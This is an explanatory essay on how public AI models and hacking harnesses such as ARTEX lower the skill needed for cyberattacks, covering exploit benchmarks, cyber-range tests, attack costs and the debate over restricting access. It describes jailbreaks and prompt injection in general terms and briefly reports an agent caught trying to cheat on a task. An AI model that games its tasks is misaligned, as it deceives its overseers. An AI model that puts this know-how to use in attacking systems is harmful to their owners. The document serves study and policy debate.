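# AI, public knowledge of security weaknesses, and the spread of dual-use capabilities to non-experts

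## What the terms mean and how the question arose

In October 2026, the US security company CrowdStrike traced a string of break-ins at South Korean banks to what looked like one inexperienced attacker, who had combined large language models with ARTEX, a free AI-driven hacking tool (Moon, 2026, *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*). Police were still examining whether one person or an organized group was responsible when Lee (2026) wrote *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*.

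Breaking into computers used to take years of study, or help from someone with that training. Publicly available AI models now do much of the work. They also find large numbers of weaknesses in software, many of which become public. Security researchers, AI companies and governments disagree about how much this raises the risk of misuse, what people should publish, and who should have access to the strongest models. Biology has a similar dispute, but computer security has a much longer record of real attacks to use as evidence.

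### Weaknesses, and what people do with them

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that lets someone make it do what its owner does not allow. In his 2017 blog post *Class Breaks*, security technologist Bruce Schneier gives the example of an electronic hotel lock with a design flaw that lets an attacker make one key card for every door. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability, such as the software that produces this key card. A patch is a change to software that removes the vulnerability, such as an update to the locks that stops the forged card from working.

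A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix because the software's maker does not yet know about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a group of scientists led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, explains that the name refers to the zero days the maker has had to prepare a patch.

*State of the Practice of Intrusion Detection Technologies* (Allen, Christie and colleagues, 2000), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, counts both programming errors and flaws in how an organization works as vulnerabilities. An organizational flaw might, for instance, let an outsider talk employees out of their passwords, which a software patch can't fix.

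A dual-use capability is one that can be used for both defense and attack. A model that finds vulnerabilities in a program helps the program's maker fix them and helps a thief exploit them. In *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, an essay of July 2026, Schneier compares this with medicine, where nobody can teach doctors to treat poisonings without also teaching them how to poison. He concludes that developers cannot remove a model's harmful abilities and keep the useful ones. The comparison fits finding vulnerabilities very well, but it fits some other parts of an attack less well, since few defenders need software that locks a victim's files for ransom.

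Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an uplift study as one that compares people who have a model with people at some baseline, such as internet access alone. If 40 of 100 beginners broke into a practice system with a model's help, and 25 of another 100 did so with a search engine, the uplift would be 15 percentage points. The result depends heavily on the baseline, because the same model will look far more dangerous if the comparison group has no help at all than if it already has ready-made hacking tools. Marginal risk, the risk that a model or a publication adds to what people could already do without it, also depends on the baseline.

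### Terms for AI systems

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools and reacting to the results. If someone asks for help with a faulty program, a chatbot suggests a fix and waits, while an agent edits the program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also specifies that an agent does this with little or no human oversight.

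A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a plan of work. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers, who runs the CrowdStrike team that investigates attackers, compares the model to a car's engine and the harness to the chassis and wheels. ARTEX is a harness. It contains no language model of its own and connects to outside ones such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, according to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026). If one company cuts off a user, the user can therefore connect the same harness to another company's model.

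An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, so its maker can neither monitor its use nor withdraw it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has released models this way. "Open-weight" is easy to confuse with "open-source," which describes ARTEX. Anyone is free to read and copy ARTEX's code, but the model that drives it may be a paid service that its maker monitors closely.

Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse or block harmful requests, such as a request for software that steals passwords. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, if a model refuses a plain request for the password-stealing software but writes it when the user rewords the request, the new wording is a jailbreak.

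### Two kinds of weakness

Two kinds of security weakness are becoming public at the same time. One is in ordinary software, such as browsers, operating systems and bank websites, where AI models are now finding flaws in large numbers. The Guardian essay *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026), about a model from the US company Anthropic, describes a "deluge of software vulnerabilities."

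The other kind of weakness is in AI systems themselves. It includes jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are hostile instructions that someone plants in material a model will read. Safeguards are improving, but people can still get around them, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of the scientists' findings by the German news site heise online. IISD, a policy institute, notes in its own summary that misuse of open-weight models is especially hard to prevent and trace.

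It helps to distinguish software flaws from jailbreaks because they harm different people. A flaw in a browser endangers the people who use it, whereas a jailbreak may harm neither the model's users nor the company that runs it, but allow someone to use the model's abilities against a third party. The repairs also differ. Once a software maker issues a patch and customers install it, the published description of the flaw loses most of its value to an attacker. An AI company can likewise change the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can remotely change the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

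One kind can also lead to the other. If a model is good at finding software flaws and only its safeguards stop it from helping criminals find them, one public jailbreak may give criminals many software vulnerabilities.

### Three things that can spread

People may pass on knowledge of a security weakness, a tool that exploits it, or a model that can produce either on request. Each of these requires less skill from the user than the one before.

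Knowledge of a vulnerability leaves the most work to the person who wants to exploit it. Schneier wrote in his newsletter, Crypto-Gram (2001), that the danger starts to rise once anyone knows of a vulnerability and keeps rising as more people learn of it. But someone who reads that a bank program has a flaw still has to understand the program, turn the description into working code, and get the code to work on a real machine that may differ from the one described, which most readers cannot do.

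A tool removes most of that labor. Schneier points out in *Class Breaks* that picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and that success with one lock does not guarantee success with the next. With the electronic hotel lock, one clever person solves the problem once and publishes the software, and then anyone can use it to open every door. Users only need to find the tool and aim it. But the tool works only against the flaw its author had in mind, so users who don't understand it are stuck when a patch arrives or the target has an unusual setup.

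A model can help with that. The user states an aim, and the model looks for a weakness, writes or fetches code, and changes the code when it fails. Meyers told ABC News that would-be hackers once had intent without ability, but "now you only need the intent to be successful." This is probably too strong. Schneier, who shares the worry, observes that current models still do better in the hands of skilled attackers. Vakaris Noreika of Nord Security, which sells security products, claims more narrowly in Communications of the ACM's *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks* that AI gives beginners the larger advantage because they start from nothing. Both observations can be true, since a beginner may gain more from a model than an expert does and still achieve less with it.

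### Script kiddies and free testing tools

Worry about unskilled attackers is much older than language models. In 1998 seven members of L0pht, a hacker group, told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier considers this claim part fact and part bravado, but uses it to recall a time when doing damage required expertise. He contrasts such experts with "script kiddies," the security world's scornful name for people who run attack code that others wrote and that they barely understand.

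By the end of the 1990s, some experts thought script kiddies had already changed who could attack a network. In January 2000, Allen and colleagues gave a warning much like those of 2026. They wrote that intruders in the 1980s had been experts who built their own methods, but that now "absolutely anyone can attack a network" because tools and exploit scripts were so easy to get. An intruder typing commands by hand could reach tens to hundreds of systems, while one using automated tools could reach thousands to tens of thousands.

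Two years later Howard Lipson of the CERT Coordination Center, which had handled internet security emergencies since 1988, described the mechanism. Sophisticated attackers routinely build toolkits that a novice can run with a mouse click, Lipson (2002) wrote in *Tracking and Tracing Cyber-Attacks*. His account follows a vulnerability through a cycle:

- A skilled intruder discovers it and breaks into a few systems.
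- Crude exploit tools circulate, and novices begin to use them.
- Someone automates the tools, their use becomes widespread, and incidents peak.
- Warnings and patches bring the number of incidents down again.

Novices enter this cycle late and in large numbers, after others have discovered the weaknesses, and do most of their damage before the patches are widely installed. Lipson was pessimistic about the last step because most internet users had too little expertise to install patches promptly. He argued that critical systems would also need a way to trace and punish attackers.

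Lipson's graph of rising attack sophistication and falling attacker knowledge runs from "low" to "high" without units, so it shows what experienced people believed rather than what anyone measured. CERT did count incidents, handling 6 in 1988 and 52,658 in 2001. But the internet also grew enormously in those years, and Allen and colleagues say the rise in incidents reflected that growth. Like every later statistic about AI and crime, these counts cannot be used to separate the effect of easier tools from the effect of more computers, more users and more things worth stealing.

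A market developed for such tools. In December 2006, Russian developers released MPack, a kit for infecting computers through websites, and sold it for $500 to $1,000 with technical support and regular updates. Underground marketplaces now sell pre-packaged AI tools that reduce the skill needed for an attack, according to the AAP press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

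MPack was a criminal product from the start, but tools written for legitimate purposes are harder to judge. Penetration testing, in which an owner hires someone to attack a system and report its weaknesses, needs much the same software as a real break-in. In 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that checked networks for known weaknesses, and critics feared that it would arm intruders. Metasploit, a free collection of exploits that H. D. Moore started in 2003, met the same objection. Supporters usually replied that serious intruders already had such tools, and that system administrators needed to see what an intruder would see. Lipson's graph of attack techniques even includes network diagnostics, which administrators use to keep systems running.

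ARTEX is a later tool of this kind. AsiaOne reports that a Chinese security engineer with the handle Autumn published it in 2026 on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with a notice that it is for learning, research and local checks, not for testing live systems. ARTEX seems new in how little it leaves the user to interpret. Older scanners produced a list of findings, and someone had to know what to do with it. With ARTEX "you basically put in the target," Meyers told ABC News.

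I would not read too much into the older warnings, in either direction.

### Three views and five questions

Banks, shops and governments moved most of their business online after 2000, even though experts said at the time that anyone could attack a network. The experts may have overrated what novices could do with a script, or they may have been right and defenders kept up. People disagree about the explanation and bring that disagreement to the debate about AI, where three views have formed.

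The first is that wider access raises the risk of misuse. On this view, many people would attack if they could but lack the skill, and some of them will attack once a model supplies it.

Others think that attacks depended less on skill than on motive, opportunity and poor defenses, because many systems have old, well-known weaknesses and a criminal without skill could already buy tools or hire help. Both sides can cite Meyers. When The Korea Herald asked him in a video interview what AI had enabled the unskilled attacker to do, he answered "All of it," but he also said that the attack succeeded because the systems had no security and "poor hygiene," as Moon reports.

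The third view is that openness protects better than secrecy. Its supporters expect publishing flaws, tools and models to help defenders more than attackers, since secrecy leaves the knowledge with those who already have it. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) supplies one premise for this view, that AI will let far more people find vulnerabilities for defense. It also warns that AI gives average criminals an outsized advantage, so the premise does not by itself show that defenders would gain more.

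A person can hold parts of more than one view, for example that AI does create new attackers and that publishing flaws is still the best answer to them. The disagreement comes down to five questions, the first two about facts and the others about policy as well:

1. Does AI help a novice succeed at an attack that would otherwise fail? If it does not, the case for restricting access loses most of its force.
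2. Have attacks by unskilled people become more common? Uplift in a trial may change little outside it if few people want to attack, or if something other than skill stops them.
3. Does restricted release, which means giving a model or its riskier abilities only to approved users, keep those abilities from misusers? It may only delay them until an open-weight model catches up.
4. Does publishing a software flaw help those who fix it or those who exploit it? Coordinated disclosure, the practice of telling the maker first and publishing after a fix or a deadline, is a compromise between the two.
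5. Who should be told about a weakness in an AI system? The developer may be able to repair it, but the people whom a misused model could harm are often somebody else's customers, or nobody's.

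## How public models and tools take over the skilled work

An intrusion, or break-in to a computer network, has several stages. Each used to require different knowledge, and AI now does much more of the work in some stages than in others.

### The stages of an intrusion

In general terms, an attacker who wants money has to get through six stages:

1. Choosing a target. The attacker had to know which organizations held something valuable and had weak enough defenses to be worth the effort.
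2. Finding a weakness. This meant working out what software the target ran, then either matching it to published vulnerabilities or discovering a new one by studying the program.
3. Using the weakness. The attacker had to get or write an exploit and make it work on the target's actual machines.
4. Moving further in. The first machine an attacker reaches may hold nothing valuable, so the attacker had to understand how companies set up their networks, accounts and passwords.
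5. Taking data. Someone had to recognize the valuable files among thousands of dull ones and copy them out before anyone noticed.
6. Profiting. Selling stolen records or extorting their owner takes criminal contacts and a way to collect payment without getting caught. Programming skill is little help here.

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the US consultancy Booz Allen, divides an attack into seven steps, from scanning the target to controlling its network. The steps don't include choosing the target beforehand or making money from the attack afterwards. Nearly all tests of AI models cover this same middle part of an attack.

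The rarest of these skills were finding new vulnerabilities and writing exploits for them. The computer scientist Brendan Dolan-Gavitt explains in NYU's *AI agents are getting better at writing code* that zero-day attacks have been rare because "there are very few people who have the expertise." *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes why exploits are so hard to write. An exploit writer may start with a program that writes a few bytes more than it should. To use that flaw to control the machine, they have to know exactly how the program arranges its memory while it runs, and then get past several layers of protection.

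### From chatbot to harness

A chatbot can explain all this, but the user still has to act on what it says. When the security company Forescout tested 50 models in 2025, a researcher asked for help, received instructions, and carried them out by hand. Only three models contributed to a reliable exploit, and even those took so much effort to use that Forescout compared them to research assistants.

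Users also had to judge whether the advice was good. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* describes how in 2025 people asked chatbots to find bugs in a file and write a report. This sometimes worked very well, but most of the reports described bugs that no one could reproduce. People submitted them anyway, flooding the programs that pay for bugs.

An agent acts for the user and does much of the checking. In 2026, Forescout repeated its test with agents that could run commands and analysis tools.

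Some skilled work suits agents better than other work. Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, argues that an agent needs a place to try things without human help and a fast, accurate way to tell whether they worked. Exploit writing offers both. The agent can work on a private copy of the software and fail as often as its budget allows, and success is easy to recognize because the program does something it should not be able to do. Moving through somebody else's network leaves less room for trial and error, because one wrong action may alert the defenders and end the attempt.

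A harness also takes over most of the planning. According to *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026), once a hacker gives a target and an objective to ARTEX or Cairn, another free harness, its agents make a plan, look for vulnerabilities, test ways in, share what they find and change tactics when something fails.

Harnesses can also supply some of the judgment that chatbot users lacked. Forescout ran a free harness called RAPTOR on OpenNDS, a program that many Wi-Fi access points and routers use for their login pages. RAPTOR raised 72 alerts and discarded 66 as false. Forescout then added an agent that tested the remaining six on a running copy of the program and ruled out four. The other two were real, previously unknown weaknesses.

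It is unclear how much the harness will matter in the future. Booz Allen argues that testing a model alone understates the risk, because the danger comes from the model, harness and tools together. But stronger models need less help. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could break into a minority of the test networks using only standard, free tools, whereas earlier models needed a custom toolkit. In one simulation, the model recognized a well-known vulnerability and wrote the exploit from memory.

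### What stays with the person

Somebody still has to want the attack and pick the victim. After a harness has copied a company's customer records, the user also has to find a buyer or a way to extort the company to make any money from them.

Supervision has decreased but not disappeared. In Forescout's tests, Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder exploit. Forescout suspects the move to agents was responsible. In 2025 the researcher could steer the model back on course, but the 2026 agent worked alone and sometimes abandoned its original plan while fixing a small typing error. Heise online's *AI and Security* reports that Heelan caught one of his agents trying to cheat. Even expert defenders watched closely at first. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how the browser's developers followed their bug-finding harness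 live and adjusted its instructions before running many copies in parallel.

Someone with no training can watch an agent too, but may not notice when it goes wrong.

### How measured ability rose

In a 2024 test that is now dated, Richard Fang and three colleagues at the University of Illinois gave an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4 a set of 15 publicly known vulnerabilities. The agent exploited 87% of them when it had the published descriptions and 7% when it did not, which suggests that it could use weaknesses others had found but could rarely find them itself.

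In 2025, researchers at UC Berkeley used AI models to search 188 open-source codebases as part of CyberGym, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models). The models found 17 new bugs, including 15 zero-days. According to NYU, this was only about 2% of the flaws.

AI models did better in the second of Forescout's two rounds of tests. The research tasks asked a model to find a specific vulnerability in a short piece of code, and the exploit tasks came from a practice site for hackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMs Fall Short in Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation* reports that 48% of models failed one research task in 2025 and 55% failed the other. That year, 93% failed at exploit development. In 2026, all the models completed both research tasks, half wrote the simpler exploit, and two wrote the harder one.

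These percentages overstate how much the models themselves improved. The 2025 round included 50 models of widely varying quality, including some from criminal forums, while the 2026 round had eight that Forescout chose partly because they had done well elsewhere. The switch from chatbots to agents also improved the results. However, one of the four models that produced no exploit, OpenAI's GPT 5.3-codex, refused to try, so its failure reflects its safeguards rather than its ability.

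Forescout concludes that the two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5, let inexperienced attackers find and exploit vulnerabilities. Its own test on real software gives less support for this, at least for Kimi. Forescout asked each model five times to find a critical vulnerability in an older version of OpenNDS. Claude succeeded three times, and once found a flaw that Forescout's analysts had missed. Kimi reported false vulnerabilities in all five runs. A beginner would have had trouble telling Claude's successful runs from its two failures or from Kimi's runs.

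*ExploitGym* is a much harder test. Wang and colleagues built it from 898 real vulnerabilities in widely used programs, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and the core of the Linux operating system. The agent starts with an input that triggers the vulnerability, so it doesn't have to find the weakness itself. It then has two hours to write an exploit that runs unauthorized code.

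Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not release to the general public, completed 157 of the tasks, or 17%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 120. Claude Opus 4.6, only two months older than Mythos Preview, completed 15, and GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed 4. The researchers had turned off the models' safeguards and the software's standard defenses. With the defenses on, success rates fell substantially but not to zero.

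An exploit counted only if it used the intended vulnerability, whereas a real attacker could use any that worked. If other routes are counted too, Mythos Preview broke in 226 times, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), an article by Anthropic staff.

Z.ai's next two releases, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, did better still, completing 29 and 105 tasks in two hours, compared with 216 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the website Tabbit's summary of the GLM-5.3 release. GLM-5.3 trailed only two US models on ExploitBench, a related benchmark of exploit writing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), though Z.ai ran the comparison itself.

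Another way to measure progress is by how long the tasks that models can complete would take a human. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research group, estimated that for security tasks this time rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for the best models of early 2026. Since 2024 it has doubled every 5.7 months, as The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports. The result depends a lot on the budget of tokens, the small units of text that models read and write and that companies charge for. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, the length of the tasks it could complete rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

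### Tests on whole networks

All of these tests cover single tasks. To test whether a model can link such tasks into an intrusion, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with vulnerabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

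Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in April 2026. By July, four publicly released closed models had done so, and the best of them succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. AISI and CAISI, its US counterpart, also tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its open-weight release. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts.

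AISI then built harder networks, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted route through it. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI had turned off the safeguards in the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

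Open-weight models have not solved Zero Energy, but they can now get through easier networks. In December 2026, AISI reported on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer Moonshot model. Kimi completed the full attack on a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so in two of ten, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). That difference is too small to rank one model above the other. Kimi refused none of the tasks, so in this case the result does describe what anyone with the files and enough computing power can get.

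### What an attack costs

In January 2026, Heelan asked AI agents to exploit a zero-day in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, under six sets of conditions. In the hardest, with many protections turned on, GPT-5.2 needed just over three hours and about $50. Heelan puts the true cost closer to $150 because he was running four agents in parallel. Reports about AI and hacking often mention exploits for about $50, and the figure in heise online's article comes from this experiment.

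He adds that QuickJS is at least ten times simpler than the equivalent part of Chrome or Firefox. *Open-weight models*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a higher price for exploits in a real browser. GLM 5.3 turned public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for about $1,000 each.

| What the money bought | Model | Cost | Source |
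|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest QuickJS exploit | GPT-5.2 | $50, or about $150 with parallel agents | Heelan |
| Average attempt at an ExploitGym task | GPT-5.5 | $34.55 | Wang and colleagues |
| Average attempt at an ExploitGym task | GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | $6.39 | Wang and colleagues |
| Cyber range attempt with 100 million tokens | Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | AISI |
| Cyber range attempt with 100 million tokens | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $46 | AISI |
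| Cyber range attempt with 100 million tokens | DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | $1.19 | AISI |
| Fastest successful attack on Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | $50 | Thesis9 |
| Successful attack on a simulated company network | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | $42 | Martin |
| Firefox exploit from a published fix | GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | about $1,000 | Epoch AI |

A low price per attempt can be misleading, because a model that nearly always fails can still cost a lot per success. GPT-5.5's total cost on ExploitGym, divided by its 120 successes, comes to about $260 per exploit. For GLM-5.1, which succeeded four times, the figure is more than $1,400, even though each attempt cost less than a fifth as much. DeepSeek V4-Pro's $1.19 also looks less impressive because the model got less far through The Last Ones than a mid-range Claude model from seven months earlier.

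These prices exclude the work of setting up the tests. Heelan found the vulnerability (with an agent of his own), built the agents, and designed an automatic check for success. A beginner could not have done this, but Heelan has published his code, so others can now build on it. Even with this work included, the savings are large, because $150 buys little of a specialist's time and, according to heise online, tasks like his would normally require at least one experienced specialist and preferably a team.

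### How far open-weight models trail

The best closed models have consistently been ahead of open-weight ones at security tasks. Their lead gives defenders time to prepare before the same abilities become available without the maker's monitoring.

In July 2026 AISI estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure came from 70 separate tasks, which AISI grades by the experience a person would need, from a technical background with little security knowledge up to more than ten years in the field. GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier at every grade. The 7-month figure came from tests on whole networks. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks, but the longer lag on networks fits with research by the security company Irregular. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*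 concludes that open-weight models lack reliability over long operations more than they lack knowledge.

Other estimates are close. Lyptus puts the lag at about 5.7 months. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated it at 6 to 7 months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

The latest evidence is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8. AISI concludes that the gap "has broadly held." Mythos 5 came out in June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its files in November, so the lag on these networks was four or five months.

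A steady lag is not very reassuring when closed models are improving quickly. In the spring of 2026, open-weight models were a few months behind and could write almost none of the exploits in ExploitGym. In November, with a similar lag, one could sometimes take over a small simulated company network from start to finish. In May, Cheng and colleagues had predicted that models at the level of Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months, and Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived at the early end of that range. Martin reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027.

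### What the benchmarks leave out

AISI's networks have no active defenders to watch for odd behavior, shut off a stolen account or disconnect a machine. The Last Ones also has no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm, and the attacker starts with access to the network. Without alarms, an agent can fail and try again, just as it can when writing an exploit against a private copy of the software. If Heelan is right about why agents are good at writing exploits, this removes what would make intrusions harder to automate. AISI warned that its December results do not necessarily show that a model could break into a well-defended network.

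Current agents may be bad at stealth. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Sabin that autonomous attacks produce a lot of suspicious activity, which could make them easier to detect. He added that this might not save the victim, because a thief only has to get the valuable information out before someone reacts. Detection is a bigger problem for a spy who wants to stay in a network for a year.

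The tests may also understate what models can do. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, and Lyptus' results show how much a bigger budget can help.

None of these benchmarks tests whether a model can choose a worthwhile target, because the testers choose the target and decide in advance what counts as success. A real attacker can spend days on a company that turns out to have nothing worth stealing. But if attacking a weakly defended company costs about as much as it does in AISI's simulations, an attacker could try a hundred of them for a few thousand dollars without first working out which are worth attacking.

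## The view that wider access raises the risk of misuse

The argument that public AI will lead to more attacks has four premises and a conclusion:

1. More people want to break into computers than know how to.
2. Lack of skill has held many of them back.
3. Public AI supplies the skill.
4. Defenses will not improve as fast as attacks.
5. Harm will therefore rise unless someone limits access to the AI.

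The four premises are empirical. The conclusion also depends on whether limits on access would work, and on a value judgment about how much trouble for honest users is justified. Some of the best-known people who make this argument accept most of the premises but don't call for limits on access.

### Who holds it, and why

Meyers of CrowdStrike says that hackers now need only intent, a claim the company bases on intrusions it has studied. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) describes CrowdStrike's research on four groups that used AI agents. Two of the groups had fairly simple harnesses and still broke into many organizations. CrowdStrike concluded that the main barrier to a bigger campaign is the budget for tokens, not difficult engineering. If so, attackers can now pay for capabilities they once had to learn. The company, which sells protection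 against hackers, expects low-skilled ones to become much more dangerous within a year.

Meyers wants to "raise the cost of doing business" for criminals, according to Nicole (2026) in *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*. This remedy has little to do with restricting models. CrowdStrike had recently helped law enforcement disrupt Sality, a network of hijacked computers that had run for 23 years.

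Schneier is interested in what people pick up while they learn. His *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, the blog version of his July 2026 essay, distinguishes understanding how to do something from being able to do it. He writes that for most of history people needed the understanding to have the ability, but that computers separated the two and AI is now widening the gap.

Schneier thinks it matters that tools can give people an ability without long training, because that training also teaches ethics. Any doctor could poison someone without leaving a trace, but murderous doctors are rare, and he credits the years of training that instill a moral code. People who get the ability from a tool are often outsiders who don't belong to a profession or follow its norms.

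A commenter on the essay, under the name Winter, suggested another explanation. Medical training may filter out dangerous people, since they would have to hide their impulses from their teachers for a decade. A tool that removes the wait would remove this filter too. But both explanations fit medicine better than hacking, which many people learn without a teacher or a license.

In a trial for AISI, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a US research institute, found that AI helped novices most with the first questions in each challenge (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). They call this "onboarding" uplift because AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. They recommend that AI laboratories avoid enabling new would-be attackers while still developing advanced security abilities. This is hard because honest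 students ask for the same basic help that gets an attacker started.

### Expected harm

A simple formula shows why new attackers could matter so much:

**expected harm per year = people with intent × share able to act × attempts each × chance of success × damage per success**

All the numbers in this example are invented. Only the share of people able to act changes.

| | Before public AI | After public AI |
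|---|---|---|
| People with intent | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share able to act | 2% | 10% |
| Attempts each per year | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 10% |
| Damage per success | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $5 million | $25 million |

If the number of people attempting attacks grows from 200 to 1,000, and they still average five attempts each and succeed one time in ten, successful attacks rise from 100 to 500. Total harm grows fivefold even though nobody has become more malicious and no single attack does more damage.

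The example assumes that the 800 newcomers are as skilled as the people who could already attack. If they succeeded one time in a hundred instead of one in ten, they would add $2 million a year rather than $20 million.

The argument also assumes that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as earlier ones. Another reader of Schneier's blog objected that a defense that stops one script kiddie will stop them all. This is a good point about well-defended organizations, especially if the newcomers all use the same few tools. It doesn't apply to poorly defended companies, because each new attacker makes it more likely that someone will try to attack them.

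*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a more serious version of the formula. For nine kinds of attack, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage. The AI of late 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine. No single factor was the main cause in all cases, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. An example that changes only the share of people able to act therefore leaves out much of what AI may do.

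The exercise also showed that the number of attackers is hard to estimate. Nine security experts gave estimates for one of the scenarios, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance that a given step would succeed. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a language model to simulate several experts. When they tested it on the ransomware scenario, some of its estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower than those of the real experts. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

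### More targets than attackers

Security analyst Adrian Sanabria (2026), in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, uses the 2016 break-in at the ride-hailing company Uber to argue that there are fewer attackers than targets. By his account, two criminals hired a programmer to write a script that tested leaked passwords on GitHub, and it found more than 100,000 working logins. The pair listed the organizations they could access with these logins, ranked them by website popularity, and found Uber at the top. They used only one other login before their arrest, leaving more than 99.99% unused.

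Sanabria concludes that an ordinary company's "saving grace" was that there were far fewer criminals than potential victims. Most companies with weak security were not attacked because criminals never got to them. If AI creates many more attackers, or lets each one attack many more companies, this protection disappears.

The figures are Sanabria's own. According to trial testimony reported by Courthouse News, the hackers did try already-leaked logins on GitHub, but they were checking whether Uber employees still used those logins. That sounds like a narrower search than the one Sanabria describes.

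The hackers may also have left the other logins alone for reasons unrelated to a shortage of attackers. Uber paid them $100,000 (Schneier, 2023, *Former Uber CISO Appealing His Conviction*), so they may have felt less need to find another victim. They could also have feared that more break-ins would get them caught.

Even if Sanabria is right about the numbers, the two attackers in this case were limited more by time than by skill. They lacked programming skill but hired someone who had it. The case therefore better supports the idea that AI will let existing criminals make more attempts than the idea that it will create new criminals. In the formula, more attempts by existing criminals would raise the attempts per person but not the share of people able to act.

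### Announcing what a model can break

Access to a model is not the only thing that can help an attacker. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of his types apply here:

- A data hazard comes from specific details. Bostrom's examples include a blueprint for a nuclear weapon. In computer security, it could be a working exploit.
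- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Showing that something is possible can be enough, because it tells others that trying to copy it may be worth the effort.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing to something that is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, and an attacker who doesn't know which are promising faces a long search. Attention from experts can shorten it.

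AI laboratories regularly announce how good their models are at hacking. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*, for example, reports that OpenAI publicized a rise in its models' success rate on capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice break-ins, from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. Such scores show criminals that AI is worth trying and show rival developers what level of ability they can reach, though they contain no exploits and so are not data hazards.

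Withholding a model after announcing what it can do may make it more appealing. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary may infer that the idea is valuable. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview but publicized its ability to write exploits.

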